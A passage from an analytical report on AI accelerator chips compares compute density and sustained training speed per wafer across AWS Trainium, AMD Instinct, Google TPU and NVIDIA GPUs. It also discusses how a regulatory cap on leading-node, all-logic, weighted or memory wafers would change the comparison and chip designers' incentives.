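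AWS gave Trainium2 more memory bandwidth relative to its compute than rival chips have. Trainium2 can perform about 230 FLOP in the time its HBM takes to deliver one byte, compared with 295 for the H100 and 560 for Google's Trillium. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen think this may have been the right choice because mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, perform fewer operations on each byte they fetch.

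AWS's documentation calls Trainium2's matrix unit a "power-optimized systolic array", and the chip uses about 500 watts. Patel and colleagues say AWS's broader goal is performance relative to total cost of ownership, which includes electricity, cooling and networking as well as chips. They also say AWS wants to deploy chips quickly. For example, it offers Trainium3 in both air-cooled and liquid-cooled racks, so that it can deploy the chips even if a liquid-cooled data centre is delayed.

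Silicon is a small part of that total cost. Epoch AI puts the median price of a 3 nm wafer at about $20,000. With the assumed yields, a wafer supplies 35 to 60 Trainium3 accelerators, so each contains roughly $330 to $580 of logic silicon. Making the dies a tenth smaller would save AWS about $30 to $60 per accelerator, which gives it little reason to delay a chip to tighten its layout. Trainium's low density is therefore much better evidence of what AWS chose to build at current prices than of the best density it could achieve.

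AWS's choice of number formats has also affected the density. Trainium3 has almost the same BF16 speed as Trainium2 because AWS put the gains from the new node into MXFP8. Patel and colleagues say that advanced users such as Anthropic can train in that format, while most other developers only know how to train in BF16. Some leading labs already use 4-bit numbers for the forward pass, which accounts for about a third of training FLOP. This could make an otherwise 8-bit run up to 1.2 times as fast on a chip that is twice as fast in FP4 as in FP8, but it would not speed up a run on Trainium3, which is no faster in 4-bit formats than in FP8.

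AWS plans a larger performance increase for Trainium4. NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3* reports that Trainium4 should have at least six times Trainium3's FP4 performance but only three times its FP8 performance. This would give Trainium4 the usual ratio, with FP4 twice as fast as FP8.

Microsoft's Maia 200, announced in January 2026, is another in-house chip made on a 3 nm process. Microsoft designed it mainly to run models and rates it at a little over 5,000 TFLOP per second in FP8, twice Trainium3's peak. Epoch AI does not track Microsoft's chips, so Maia's wafer use is harder to estimate. Even if Maia has two compute dies of the largest printable size, its FP8 density would be 2.9 TFLOP per second per mm², slightly above the B200's. With a single die, it would be at least 5.8. Maia may therefore provide much more FP8 compute per mm² than Trainium3, but it is unproven for training.

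### How AMD builds an accelerator from two nodes

In AMD's recent Instinct GPUs, small compute dies made on a leading process node sit on top of larger base dies made on an older node. The base dies hold cache, memory controllers and links to other chips. AMD attaches the compute dies to the base dies with hybrid bonding, which joins copper contacts directly. It then uses advanced packaging to connect the base dies to each other and to the HBM.

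The circuits in the base dies shrink less than multipliers do on a newer node, and ServeTheHome reports that AMD saw few benefits in moving the 6 nm base dies of its MI350 series to a smaller process. Keeping the base dies on an older process saves expensive leading-node wafers even without a cap.

The table gives the main figures for three generations. The peaks come from AMD's specifications and Wccftech's *AMD to Battle NVIDIA AI Dominance*. The areas for the MI300X and MI355X are widely repeated estimates or are derived from them, and those for the MI455X are upper limits.

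| | MI300X | MI355X | MI455X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 8 on 5 nm | 8 on 3 nm | 8 on 2 nm |
| Other logic dies | 4 on 6 nm | 2 on 6 nm | 4 on 3 nm |
| Area of compute dies (mm²) | 920 (8 × 115) | 880 (8 × 110) | Up to 1,716 |
| Area of other logic dies (mm²) | 1,480 (4 × 370) | About 1,480 | Up to 1,716, plus two I/O dies |
| Dense 16-bit peak (TFLOP/s) | 1,300 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Dense FP8 peak (TFLOP/s) | 2,610 | 5,030 | 20,100 |
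| FP8 density, compute dies only (TFLOP/s per mm²) | 2.8 | 5.7 | At least 11.7 |
| FP8 density, all logic dies (TFLOP/s per mm²) | 1.1 | 2.1 | At most half the figure above |

The MI355X's peak is easy to confirm. Tom's Hardware's *Inside the Instinct MI355X* reports that each compute unit, AMD's equivalent of an NVIDIA core, performs 8,192 FP8 operations per clock cycle:

8,192 operations × 256 compute units × 2.4 GHz = 5,030 TFLOP/s

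The die areas are less certain. According to the article, AMD fitted nearly twice the throughput into the same die area as in the MI300X. This is consistent with the estimates of 110 and 115 mm² per compute die, but the article gives neither number. TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI350X Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2025) covers both types of die, but only paying customers can see the results. For the MI355X's base dies, the table uses the MI300X's total area, an assumption based on AMD having replaced four dies with two larger ones.

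AMD and AWS both moved from 5 nm to 3 nm. In FP8, the MI355X is 1.93 times as fast as the MI300X, and Trainium3 is 1.94 times as fast as Trainium2. AMD also nearly doubled the 16-bit speed, while AWS left it almost unchanged. But AMD let its chip draw up to 1,400 watts, whereas Patel and colleagues say that AWS kept to the previous generation's power budget. AWS's greater specialisation did not give it a larger gain in density from the same change of node.

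AMD's small dies also help yield when a process is new. Patel and colleagues reported in December 2025 that the defect density of N3P, the version of 3 nm used in both Trainium3 and the MI355X, was improving more slowly than expected. At 0.005 defects per mm² instead of the 0.001 assumed here, the number of usable dies per wafer would fall by 30 to 42 percent for Trainium3 but by only 10 percent for the MI355X. AMD also includes spare compute units so that it can use dies with defects. According to Chips and Cheese's *AMD's CDNA 4 Architecture Announcement*, AMD enables 32 of the 36 compute units on each MI355X compute die, compared with 38 of 40 on the MI300X.

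### AMD's separate chips for AI and science

AMD has split its newest generation, the MI400 series, into versions for different markets. Tom's Hardware's *AMD touts Instinct MI430X, MI440X, and MI455X AI accelerators* describes the MI440X and MI455X as optimised for narrow number formats. The MI430X fully supports the wider formats that scientific simulations need.

This choice greatly affects peak throughput. AMD rates the MI430X at 288 TFLOP per second in double precision and 9,200 in FP4. The MI455X, launched in July 2026, reaches only 5 in double precision but 40,300 in FP4. Both have up to 256 cores and the same HBM capacity and bandwidth. If their compute dies are similar in size, a wafer of MI455X dies has over four times the FP4 compute of a wafer of MI430X dies. The advantage for training is probably smaller, but the two chips show how far a GPU maker can specialise without designing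 what the industry would call a custom chip.

Like Trainium3, the MI455X favours narrow formats over BF16. Its FP8 speed is four times that of the MI355X, while its 16-bit speed is only twice as high. Some older tables list the MI455X's 16-bit speed as 10,000 TFLOP per second, but AMD's specifications show that this is the speed with sparsity.

### The MI355X counted twice

The MI355X has either the highest density of any chip in its generation or an ordinary one, depending on which dies count:

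3 nm dies only: 5,030 ÷ 880 = 5.7 TFLOP/s per mm²

All logic dies: 5,030 ÷ (880 + 1,480) = 2.1 TFLOP/s per mm²

The first figure puts it slightly above Ironwood and at about twice the B200's density. The second puts it well below Ironwood and somewhat below both the B200 and the older H100. The area of the base dies is uncertain, but AMD stacks four compute dies on each one, so the base dies must cover at least as much area as the compute dies. Counting the base dies therefore reduces the density by at least half, to 2.9 or less. It would be 1.9 if both base dies were as large as lithography allows.

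Published comparisons also depend on which silicon is counted. Golden and colleagues found that the MI300X had about the same compute per square millimetre as the H100. With the areas above, the MI300X has 1.17 times the H100's FP8 density if only its compute dies are counted, and 0.45 times if its base dies are counted too. Their result is therefore consistent only with leaving out most or all of the base silicon.

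Converting these areas into wafers requires a separate count for each node. A 3 nm wafer holds 554 dies of 110 mm², enough for 65 MI355X accelerators under the same yield assumptions as before. A 6 nm wafer holds 67 base dies of 740 mm², enough for 27 accelerators. Each 3 nm wafer therefore needs about 2.4 wafers of base dies. Under a cap of 1,000 wafers that covered only leading nodes, AMD could make about 65,000 MI355X accelerators and use another 2,400 wafers outside the cap. If the cap covered both types of wafer equally, the total would fall to about 19,000 accelerators.

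The next table extends this calculation to other chips. The last column weights wafers by node, as an example. It counts a 5 nm wafer as 0.875 of a 3 nm wafer, the ratio of their median prices according to Epoch AI, and assumes 0.5 for a 6 nm wafer.

| FP8 peak per counted wafer (thousand TFLOP/s) | Only 3 and 5 nm wafers count | All logic wafers count equally | Logic wafers weighted by node |
|---|---|---|---|
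| MI355X | 329 | 97 | 149 |
| Ironwood | 203 to 254 | 203 to 254 | 203 to 254 |
| Trainium3 | 87 to 152 | 87 to 152 | 87 to 152 |
| MI300X | 163 | 56 | 90 |
| B200 | 99 to 110 | 99 to 110 | 114 to 125 |
| H100 | 95 | 95 | 108 |

The MI355X leads by a wide margin in the first column. It would lose that lead to the highest estimate for Ironwood only if its compute dies were larger than about 140 mm². In the second column it is roughly level with the H100 and the B200. Even with the smallest base dies that could hold the compute dies, it would reach only about 148,000 TFLOP per second and stay behind Ironwood. Ironwood's figures in the last two columns are slightly too high because they leave out its three small chiplets. All of AMD's figures may be too high because they don't include any extra packaging failures that stacking dies may cause compared with placing them side by side.

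### A cap on leading-node wafers

Counting only leading-node wafers would reward designers for moving cache and external connections to older nodes. They could use the freed space for more multipliers, or shrink the compute dies and get more from each counted wafer. The total silicon in each accelerator might grow even as the counted amount fell.

In AMD's MI355X, each compute die has 4 MB of second-level cache, for a total of 32 MB. The MI455X, according to AMD, has 192 MB of this cache, placed on two "fabric and cache" dies under the compute dies. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* explains that the circuits on these dies and on two separate input/output dies gain little from the densest manufacturing process.

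Other companies could do the same. Marvell, a chip design company, proposed a version of Trainium3 with the input and output circuits on a separate chiplet. AWS chose a rival design that kept them on the compute dies, mainly because Marvell had been slow to deliver Trainium2, according to Patel and colleagues. A cap on leading-node wafers would have given AWS a reason to prefer Marvell's layout.

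The MI455X also shows how quickly a definition of "leading-node" could go out of date. AMD makes the chip's compute dies at 2 nm and its cache and input/output dies at 3 nm. A cap written for the MI355X that covered 3 nm, 5 nm and newer wafers would count every logic die in the MI455X. A cap that covered only the newest node at any given time would count just the compute dies. Under the first cap, AMD could avoid part of the limit by moving the cache dies back to 6 nm, which would make the chip somewhat slower and less power-efficient.

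Counting all logic dies instead of only the 2 nm silicon changes the ranking of the newest chips. In FP4, the MI455X delivers at least 23.5 TFLOP per second per mm² of 2 nm silicon, compared with 20.4 to 21.9 for NVIDIA's Rubin on a 3 nm process. If all the MI455X's logic dies are counted, their total area would have to be less than about 1,975 mm² to match Rubin. Two base dies near the lithography limit would leave only about 260 mm² for the eight compute dies and two input/output dies, which is not plausible.

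A cap on leading nodes has the advantage of involving few fabs, and outsiders can roughly check how many wafers those fabs make. Epoch AI estimates wafer counts by dividing TSMC's revenue from each node by an estimated wafer price, and its 3 nm counts for 2025 were 4 to 13 percent higher than separate estimates by SemiAnalysis. But checking total output would reveal little about compliance, because AI accelerators used only about 10 percent of leading-node wafers in 2025. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four AI chip designers together.

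### Counting all logic wafers

A cap on all logic wafers would remove the advantage of moving circuits to an older node, because an accelerator's base dies would count whichever process was used. The rule would have to exclude silicon without working circuits, such as the two blank pieces in Trainium2 that only support the package.

It would also make old nodes unattractive, because a 6 nm wafer would use up as much of the cap as a 2 nm wafer while holding far fewer transistors. Designers would have reason to move everything to the newest process, including cache that hardly shrinks. AMD's layered design would lose much of its appeal, and demand would increase for fabs that are already in short supply. Chen (2026) reported in September 2026, in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, that both 3 nm and 2 nm capacity remained scarce.

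Administration would be harder too. Inspectors would have to follow base dies through older production lines, where most wafers go into products other than AI accelerators. They could instead count at the packaging plant, where all of an accelerator's dies are assembled. For each model, the designer would declare every die's area, node and yield, and the administrator would use these figures to convert the number of finished accelerators into a number of wafers. Epoch AI makes the same conversion from estimates, but an official count would need the confidential figures. Inspectors could check the areas and nodes by taking accelerators apart. TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis* identifies the nodes in a purchased MI300X and measures how much area goes to logic, memory and input/output. Yields are harder to check this way because failed dies never reach the market,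 so inspectors would need the fab's test records.

### Weighting wafers by node

A weighted cap would count a wafer from an older node as a fraction of one from a new node. With the weights in the table, the MI355X would supply 149,000 TFLOP per second per unit of the cap, which is between its results under the two simpler rules. AMD could still benefit from placing cache on an older node where that made technical sense.

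The weights would be hard to agree on. Prices are convenient, but Epoch AI notes that they vary between customers and with the maturity of the node, and a foundry could change them. They also do not reflect how much circuitry a wafer holds. In Epoch AI's median estimates, a 3 nm wafer costs about 14 percent more than a 5 nm wafer. If it fits 30 percent more of a typical mix of logic and memory, price weights would still encourage designers to use the newer node. Weights based on transistor density would partly correct this mismatch, but logic, cache and input/output circuits shrink at different rates, so no single ratio would suit every die.

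The administrator would have to set a weight for each new process, and companies would lobby over it. Setting the weight for 6 nm wafers at 0.3 instead of 0.5 would raise the MI355X's result from 149,000 to about 191,000 TFLOP per second without any change to the chip. But few weights would be needed, since many chip designs share each process.

### Including interposers and memory

The widest count would add the wafers used for packaging and HBM, which are easier to attribute to AI than logic wafers. Epoch AI estimates that the four main designers used about 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and 90 percent of HBM by value in 2025. An administrator could monitor almost the whole supply of packaging and HBM without having to separate AI chips from phone processors.

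But counting interposer wafers in the same total as logic wafers would distort it. Epoch AI's figures imply that the four designers used roughly 550,000 CoWoS wafers and about 380,000 leading-node logic wafers in 2025. An interposer is mostly wiring, so counting the two kinds of wafer equally would give the wiring more weight than the circuits that do the arithmetic. Companies could also avoid the count by changing the interposer's material. According to Patel and colleagues, Trainium3's interposer is made of polymer and copper instead of silicon. A cap on silicon interposers would therefore not cover it, though a cap on packaging capacity would.

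Memory would dominate the total even more if it were counted. The MI355X has eight HBM stacks with 12 layers each. At 11 by 11 mm per layer, that is about 11,600 mm² of memory silicon, nearly five times the area of the accelerator's logic dies. If memory and logic silicon counted equally, the MI355X would have an FP8 density of 0.36 TFLOP per second per mm². Trainium3, with four 12-layer stacks, would have 0.36 to 0.38. The two densities would be almost equal, and differences in how well the chips use their logic silicon would hardly affect them.

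Designers could then gain most by leaving out memory, which would raise the peak compute allowed under a cap but make the chips less useful for training. Separate limits on logic wafers and HBM would avoid this trade-off, but they would require a second quota system covering SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the three companies that make HBM.

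## From peak speed to sustained training speed

A chip's stated peak speed assumes that every matrix unit works in every clock cycle and that the clock runs at its highest speed. During training, however, the clock slows when the chip reaches its power limit, and the matrix units sit idle while the chip fetches data, exchanges results with other chips or runs the operations between matrix multiplications.

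Training utilisation includes both losses. If a GPU multiplies large matrices at 75 percent of its peak speed but spends only 55 percent of its time doing so, it averages 41 percent of its peak. The clock speed depends mainly on the chip, its power supply and its cooling, while the idle time also depends on the software and the network between chips.

### Why clocks fall under load

A circuit uses energy each time it switches, in proportion to the square of the voltage. A chip's power draw is therefore roughly:

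Power = background power + constant × voltage² × clock frequency

A faster clock leaves each transistor less time to switch, so above a certain speed the transistors need a higher voltage. Power then rises much faster than speed. If voltage had to rise in proportion to the clock, running 10 percent faster would take 33 percent more power, ignoring background power.

GPUs continuously adjust their voltage and clock to stay within a power limit. According to Patel and colleagues, NVIDIA and AMD calculate their stated peak speeds from the highest clock a chip could reach, even if it reaches that clock only intermittently.

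Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, measured the effect on a B200 with a limit of 1,000 watts. They multiplied two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices in an 8-bit format, which takes 1.1 trillion FLOP. The fastest routine in NVIDIA's own library used 403 millijoules and 482,000 clock cycles. At 1,000 watts, 403 millijoules last 0.403 milliseconds, which gives:

Clock: 482,000 cycles ÷ 0.403 ms = 1.2 GHz

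Speed: 1.1 trillion FLOP ÷ 0.403 ms = 2,730 TFLOP/s

NVIDIA's stated FP8 peak is 4,500 TFLOP per second, so the B200 sustained 61 percent of it. Liu and colleagues say the tensor cores are typically busy for about 95 percent of the cycles in large multiplications. On that basis, the stated peak requires a clock of about 1.87 GHz. The B200 ran at a slower clock, which explains nearly all of the shortfall.

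At the power limit, saving energy matters more than saving cycles. One version of a routine by Liu and colleagues took 475,000 cycles and 396 millijoules. Another took 485,000 cycles but only 381 millijoules, and it was nearly 4 percent faster because the chip could run at a higher clock speed. In the default routine of PyTorch, an AI framework, moving data accounted for 18 percent of the energy, even though none of that movement delayed the tensor cores. Simpler data paths might therefore make a systolic array faster as well as smaller.

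The power limit also reduces the benefit of extra circuits. The B200's two dies have similar power budgets, and Liu and colleagues found that the die with more active cores runs them at a lower clock speed. NVIDIA enables 74 of the 80 cores on each die, according to Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia's B200*. Switching off the other six probably reduces sustained speed by less than 7.5 percent, because the remaining cores can run a little faster. For the same reason, adding 10 percent more multipliers without supplying more power would increase sustained speed by less than 10 percent.

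### What matrix-multiplication tests have found

In November 2025, Patel and colleagues reported the percentage of stated peak speed that GPUs reached in large matrix multiplications chosen to maximise speed. The Hopper generation, which includes the H100, reached about 80 percent. Blackwell was in the 70s, and AMD's MI300 series was in the 50s to 60s.

Liu and colleagues measured 61 percent on the B200, which is lower than Patel and colleagues' range for Blackwell. The length of the tests may explain the difference. A B200 can draw about 1,100 watts for the first few hundred milliseconds after an idle period, and Liu and colleagues found that it runs 13 to 21 percent faster during that time, which would raise 61 percent to between 69 and 73 percent. They excluded this period by running each test for three seconds and discarding the first second. Training runs last for weeks, so the steady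 speed is more relevant to them.

The measured speed also depends on the values in the matrices. Circuits use little energy when their inputs do not change, so a chip multiplying matrices full of zeros can run at a higher clock speed than it could in training. Liu and colleagues used random numbers from a normal distribution, which is more realistic.

Blackwell probably sustains a smaller share of its peak than Hopper because it has less power per die. The H100 has one compute die and a 700-watt limit. The B200 has two dies of about the same size, each with a higher stated peak than the H100's, but its 1,000-watt limit allows only 500 watts per die. These limits include the power for memory.

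AMD now distinguishes three speeds for its GPUs, which Evan Masters explains on the company's blog (*Posts by Evan Masters*). Peak FLOPs is the theoretical maximum. Max-achievable FLOPs is the highest speed a GPU sustains across a range of matrix sizes. Typical attained FLOPs, which AMD introduced in October 2026, is the average speed over a fixed set of matrix multiplications that AMD selects before testing. This average should be closer to training speed than the other two, since real models are not limited to the matrix sizes that suit the chip.

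Custom chips have had much less independent testing than GPUs. In 2026, SemiAnalysis published low-level tests of Blackwell and said it planned similar ones for TPUs, Trainium and the architecture in AMD's MI355X. Patel and colleagues expect TPUs to come closer to their stated peaks than GPUs do, because Google has rated its chips more cautiously.

*Benchmarking the Performance and Energy Efficiency of AI Accelerators for AI Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), an early study, supports this expectation. Google's TPU v2 came close to its peak speed in large operations and reached about 99 percent of it in one type. NVIDIA's V100 reached up to 97 percent in ordinary arithmetic, but its utilisation was 9 to 31 percent lower in matrix multiplications on its tensor cores. These chips are several generations old. Ironwood packs far more compute into each square millimetre than TPU v2, so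 it may be harder to supply with enough power.

### More power for the same silicon

A company can get more compute from a wafer by giving each chip more power and better cooling. AMD's MI350X and MI355X use the same silicon, but the MI350X has a 1,000-watt limit and a 2.2 GHz top clock, while the MI355X has a 1,400-watt limit and a 2.4 GHz top clock. Their stated peak speeds differ by only 9 percent, in line with the difference in their top clocks.

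The difference in sustained speed could be larger. Suppose both chips are at their power limits and background power is negligible. Then 40 percent more power gives 12 percent more speed if voltage has to rise in proportion to the clock, and 40 percent more if voltage can stay the same. The true gain depends on the chips' clock speeds. Liu and colleagues found that the B200's voltage is nearly flat at low clocks and rises steeply near the top speed, so extra power helps most when a chip is running far below its top clock.

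Stated peaks can hide this effect, as AMD's older MI300X and MI325X show. The two chips have the same compute dies. SemiAnalysis' *AMD Instinct MI325X* lists the MI325X at 1,000 watts and 2,615 TFLOP per second in FP8, and AMD (2024) gives the same peak for the MI300X, which is limited to 750 watts. The MI325X should sustain a higher speed in long multiplications, but a comparison of stated peaks would rate the two chips as equal. NVIDIA, by contrast, gives the B200 an 11 percent higher stated peak in a GB200 system, where its power limit is about 1,200 watts.

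During its short period at 1,100 watts, the B200 ran 13 to 21 percent faster on about 10 percent more power. Speed can rise by a larger share than power because background power stays the same. But a chip that has just been idle is also cooler and leaks less current, so a permanent increase in power would probably help less.

Running a B200 constantly at its advertised clock would take much more power. Golden and colleagues found that idle A100s and H100s draw about 20 percent of their rated power. If the B200's background power is the same share of its rating, about 800 of its 1,000 watts rise with the clock. Raising the clock from 1.2 to 1.87 GHz would then require about 1,450 watts even at constant voltage, and more in practice because the voltage would have to rise. The same silicon would do about 1.6 times as much matrix multiplication at the higher clock.

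*Thinking Bigger With AI* (Manne, 2026) lists the limits on a chip's power as its rated thermal design, the wiring that delivers the current, the temperature of the silicon and the cooling system. Extra power also makes each operation use more energy. If 40 percent more power gives 12 percent more speed, each FLOP takes 25 percent more energy. Chip designers have repeatedly accepted this trade-off, and the rated power of a data-centre GPU has risen from about 300 watts to as much as 1,400 in four generations.

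Custom chips can also gain speed from more power. Trainium2's 500 watts come to 0.4 to 0.6 watts per square millimetre of compute die, compared with about 0.9 for the H100 and 0.6 for the B200. AWS could probably run a later Trainium faster by designing it for more power. Google could do the same with TPUs, though this would make them somewhat less reliable. A GPU that slows down under load can run faster with more power and no redesign, but a TPU that already holds its stated clock would also need a higher clock rating.

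A wafer cap would not limit gains from bigger power supplies and liquid cooling, because these don't require more silicon per chip. Both GPUs and custom chips could benefit from them.

### What else slows a training run

Even if the clock never slowed, training would fall well short of the peak. Some steps between matrix multiplications do little arithmetic on each number they fetch, so HBM bandwidth limits their speed. When a model is spread over many chips, each chip regularly waits for results from others. After the backward pass, the chips must also combine their gradients. Over a long run, hardware failures add time for restarting and repeating lost work.

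Software determines how much of this waiting overlaps with useful work. Lambda, a cloud company that rents out NVIDIA GPUs, tuned ten training workloads on B200 and GB300 systems with 8 to 128 GPUs. It raised utilisation by more than 25 percent, with a median gain of about 35 percent over an industry baseline, without changing the models or the data. Lambda has an interest in showing what its engineers can do, but the result is plausible. It means two companies with identical chips could get very different amounts of training from them.

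Patel and colleagues assume utilisations of 30 percent for GPUs and 40 percent for TPUs when they compare training costs. These figures are assumptions, unlike the matrix-multiplication results in the same article. They call 30 percent a good rule of thumb for NVIDIA GPUs and say skilled engineers at Google or Anthropic could potentially achieve 40 percent on TPUs.

The assumed utilisations, 30 percent for Blackwell and 40 percent for Ironwood, differ by about as much as clock speeds alone would cause. If Blackwell sustains 75 percent of its peak speed in matrix multiplications and Ironwood sustains 95 percent, these utilisations imply that Blackwell keeps 40 percent of its sustained speed after other losses and Ironwood keeps 42 percent. The assumptions are therefore reasonable if TPUs run at their stated clock speeds and waste about as much time as GPUs. But a TPU advantage of a third is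 no larger than the gain Lambda reports from tuning, so a well-tuned GPU run could match an average TPU run.

### Training results on the four families

The most useful published utilisation figures are a few years old. In 2022 Google reported 46 percent for PaLM, a language model trained on TPU v4 chips. In 2024 Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3, trained in BF16 on up to 16,000 H100s. The H100 reaches about 80 percent of its peak speed in matrix multiplications, so other losses roughly halved the remaining speed in Meta's training.

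Utilisation looks lower for runs in FP8. DeepSeek reported that the main training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.66 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same matrix speed but slower links between GPUs. The run needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so each GPU averaged about 340 TFLOP per second. That is 35 percent of the BF16 peak but only 17 percent of the FP8 peak, although DeepSeek used FP8 for most multiplications. It is also below the roughly 380 to 425 TFLOP per second that Meta achieved in BF16. The slower links and a model design that requires more communication probably explain part of the shortfall. A utilisation figure from a BF16 run should therefore not be applied to a chip's FP8 peak.

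More recent results mostly compare the speeds of two chips without giving their utilisation. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025) reports that a B200 trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights 1.55 times as fast as an H200. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and AMD's *Supercharging AI and HPC* notes that NVIDIA gives both the same peak speeds. The B200's stated BF16 peak is 2.27 times the H200's, so it achieved about two-thirds of the speedup expected from the peak speeds.

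The B200 uses two dies, each about the size of the H200's single die, so it trained this model at only 0.78 times the H200's speed per die. The model is tiny by current standards, and small matrices make it hard to keep a large GPU fully used. The B200 would probably compare better on a frontier model. Still, the result suggests that Blackwell's higher stated peak does not necessarily mean more training per wafer.

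In early tests, AMD's MI300X performed worse than its specifications suggested. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024) reached this conclusion after spending five months comparing it with the H100 and H200, mainly for training.

The MI355X has done much better in MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X Examining Next Generation Enterprise AI Performance* (2025) reports that it was about 10 percent faster than NVIDIA's B200 at fine-tuning Llama 2, a model with 70 billion weights. Its stated FP8 peak is 12 percent higher than the B200's, so the two GPUs may have used a similar share of their peaks. Signal65 also found the MI355X 2.93 times as fast as the MI300X, although its stated peak is only 1.93 times as high. Better software, faster memory or a different number format must account for the rest of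 the speedup.

This MLPerf test is a limited guide to training a new model. It uses LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains only a small set of added weights, and it can run on a single server with eight GPUs. Signal65's paper also sets out to explain why the MI355X outperforms the B200, so its choice of tests may favour AMD.

There is less evidence on the newest custom chips. Anthropic and Google both train leading models on TPUs, so large runs on them are practical, but neither company appears to have published a utilisation figure for Ironwood. AWS does not appear to have published one for a frontier-scale run on Trainium2 or Trainium3 either.

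In 2019 Wang and colleagues reported that a TPU v3 board with four chips trained a small Transformer about 1.7 times as fast as a single V100 GPU. Per chip, the TPU reached about 44 percent of the V100's speed. The V100 used only 4 percent of its tensor cores' peak, so the software and the small model probably affected the result more than either chip's design.

The same study shows that memory bandwidth can limit the speed gained from adding multipliers. TPU v3 had 2.3 times the peak speed of TPU v2 but only 1.5 times the memory bandwidth, and it trained the tested models 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast.

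### Ironwood and Blackwell in an inference test

The best independent comparison of Ironwood with Blackwell is of inference, not training. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) measured how fast each chip could serve Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights, in FP8. Each request had about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. When each user received 20 tokens per second, Ironwood processed 9,364 tokens per second per chip, counting both input and output. The B200 processed 8,903 and the B300 (Blackwell Ultra) 8,925.

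Ironwood was therefore about 5 percent faster than the B200, close to the 3 percent difference in their stated FP8 peaks. At most other response speeds, Ibarra and colleagues found that the TPU did not lead on raw throughput. If Ironwood generally used a third more of its peak than Blackwell did, as the assumptions of 40 and 30 percent imply, it should have led by much more than 5 percent. But Google's software for outside customers was still in private testing. A recent change, which moved part of the communication between chips onto the TPU's SparseCores, had raised throughput on this workload by 4 to 14 percent.

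Ironwood's compute dies are much smaller, so equal speed per chip still gives it a large advantage per wafer. Based on the estimated die areas, it processed 1.6 to 2.1 times as many tokens per square millimetre at 20 tokens per second per user.

The result applies only partly to training. Reading the input resembles the forward pass of training, because in both the chip processes many tokens at once and does a lot of arithmetic. Writing the output, one token at a time for each user, depends more on memory bandwidth. Golden and colleagues found that NVIDIA GPUs drew 75 to 100 percent of their rated power while reading input but only about 50 to 60 percent while writing output. A GPU is therefore less likely to slow its clock when writing output than in training.

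Inference also leaves out the backward pass, the weight updates and the communication between thousands of chips. In Ibarra and colleagues' test, Google's software divided the model among eight devices. SemiAnalysis' *TPUv7 Ironwood* explains that each of an Ironwood chip's two dies works as a separate device, so the test used only four chips. It gives good evidence that Ironwood's matrix units and memory work about as well as the B200's in FP8, but little evidence of how either chip would perform in a large training cluster.

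### Sustained compute per wafer

The table combines these results with the earlier peak speeds per wafer to show the speed that all the accelerators from one wafer could sustain in large matrix multiplications. For the MI300X and MI355X, it gives one row for a cap that counts only leading-node wafers and another for a cap that counts all logic wafers equally.

The H100 and MI300X ranges use the shares of peak speed that Patel and colleagues reported. The lower end of the B200 range comes from Liu and colleagues, and the upper end from Patel and colleagues. The shares for the other chips are assumptions. The ranges for the TPUs and Trainium are wide because a custom chip might hold its stated clock speed or slow down as much as Blackwell. The MI355X could fall as far short of its peak as the MI300X or come as close to it as Blackwell.

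| Chip | Share of peak sustained | Basis for the share | BF16 per wafer (thousand TFLOP/s) | FP8 per wafer (thousand TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80% | Test | 38 | 76 |
| B200 | 61% to 79% | Tests | 30 to 43 | 60 to 87 |
| Trillium | 60% to 95% | Assumption | 25 to 80 | 25 to 80 |
| Ironwood | 60% to 95% | Assumption | 61 to 121 | 122 to 241 |
| Trainium3 | 60% to 95% | Assumption | 14 to 38 | 52 to 144 |
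| MI300X, 5 nm wafers only | 50% to 69% | Test | 41 to 56 | 82 to 112 |
| MI300X, all logic wafers | 50% to 69% | Test | 14 to 19 | 28 to 39 |
| MI355X, 3 nm wafers only | 50% to 79% | Assumption | 82 to 129 | 165 to 260 |
| MI355X, all logic wafers | 50% to 79% | Assumption | 24 to 38 | 49 to 77 |

Training speeds would be lower than these peaks, at roughly half the BF16 column, based on Meta's Llama 3 run. For a wafer of H100s, half is 19,000 TFLOP per second, close to the 18,400 in the earlier worked example. Judging by DeepSeek's run, FP8 training may lose considerably more than half of peak speed, so the FP8 column is better for comparing chips than for predicting how fast they would train. Even that comparison assumes that every chip loses a similar share of its time to memory, communication and software.

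Ironwood still leads the B200 and H100. It would fall to the B200's highest value only if it sustained less than about 43 percent of its peak, a smaller share than any GPU sustained in these tests. The earlier caveats about Ironwood's die area and process node also apply here.

At peak speed, a wafer of B200s has about 4 to 16 percent more FP8 compute than a wafer of H100s. At sustained speeds, it could have anywhere from 21 percent less to 14 percent more, so the B200's lead is no longer certain. The H100's 80 percent figure may also include a short-lived boost, which would bring the two closer if the B200 is at the lower end of its range. Supplying the B200 with more power would raise its compute per wafer by more than correcting any likely error in its die area.

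AMD's position depends even more on which wafers count. When only leading-node wafers count, the MI355X stays well ahead of both NVIDIA GPUs, but its lead over Ironwood is no longer certain. The MI300X also stays ahead of the H100, though its lead shrinks from 1.7 times to between 1.1 and 1.5 times. When all logic wafers count, the MI355X goes from roughly level with the H100 to probably behind it, and the MI300X falls to half the H100's speed or less.

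Trainium3 remains behind Ironwood unless it sustains a much larger share of its peak than Ironwood does. Its rank against the B200 in FP8 is still unclear because its die area and sustained clock are uncertain. It probably trails the B200 in BF16. Trillium could be ahead of or behind the H100 in BF16. It would match the H100 in FP8 only if its die were near the smallest plausible size and it lost almost no clock speed.

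## How a wafer cap would change design incentives

Companies designed all the chips compared so far when they could usually buy more wafers. A binding wafer cap would remove that option, so designers may aim for higher densities than those of current chips.

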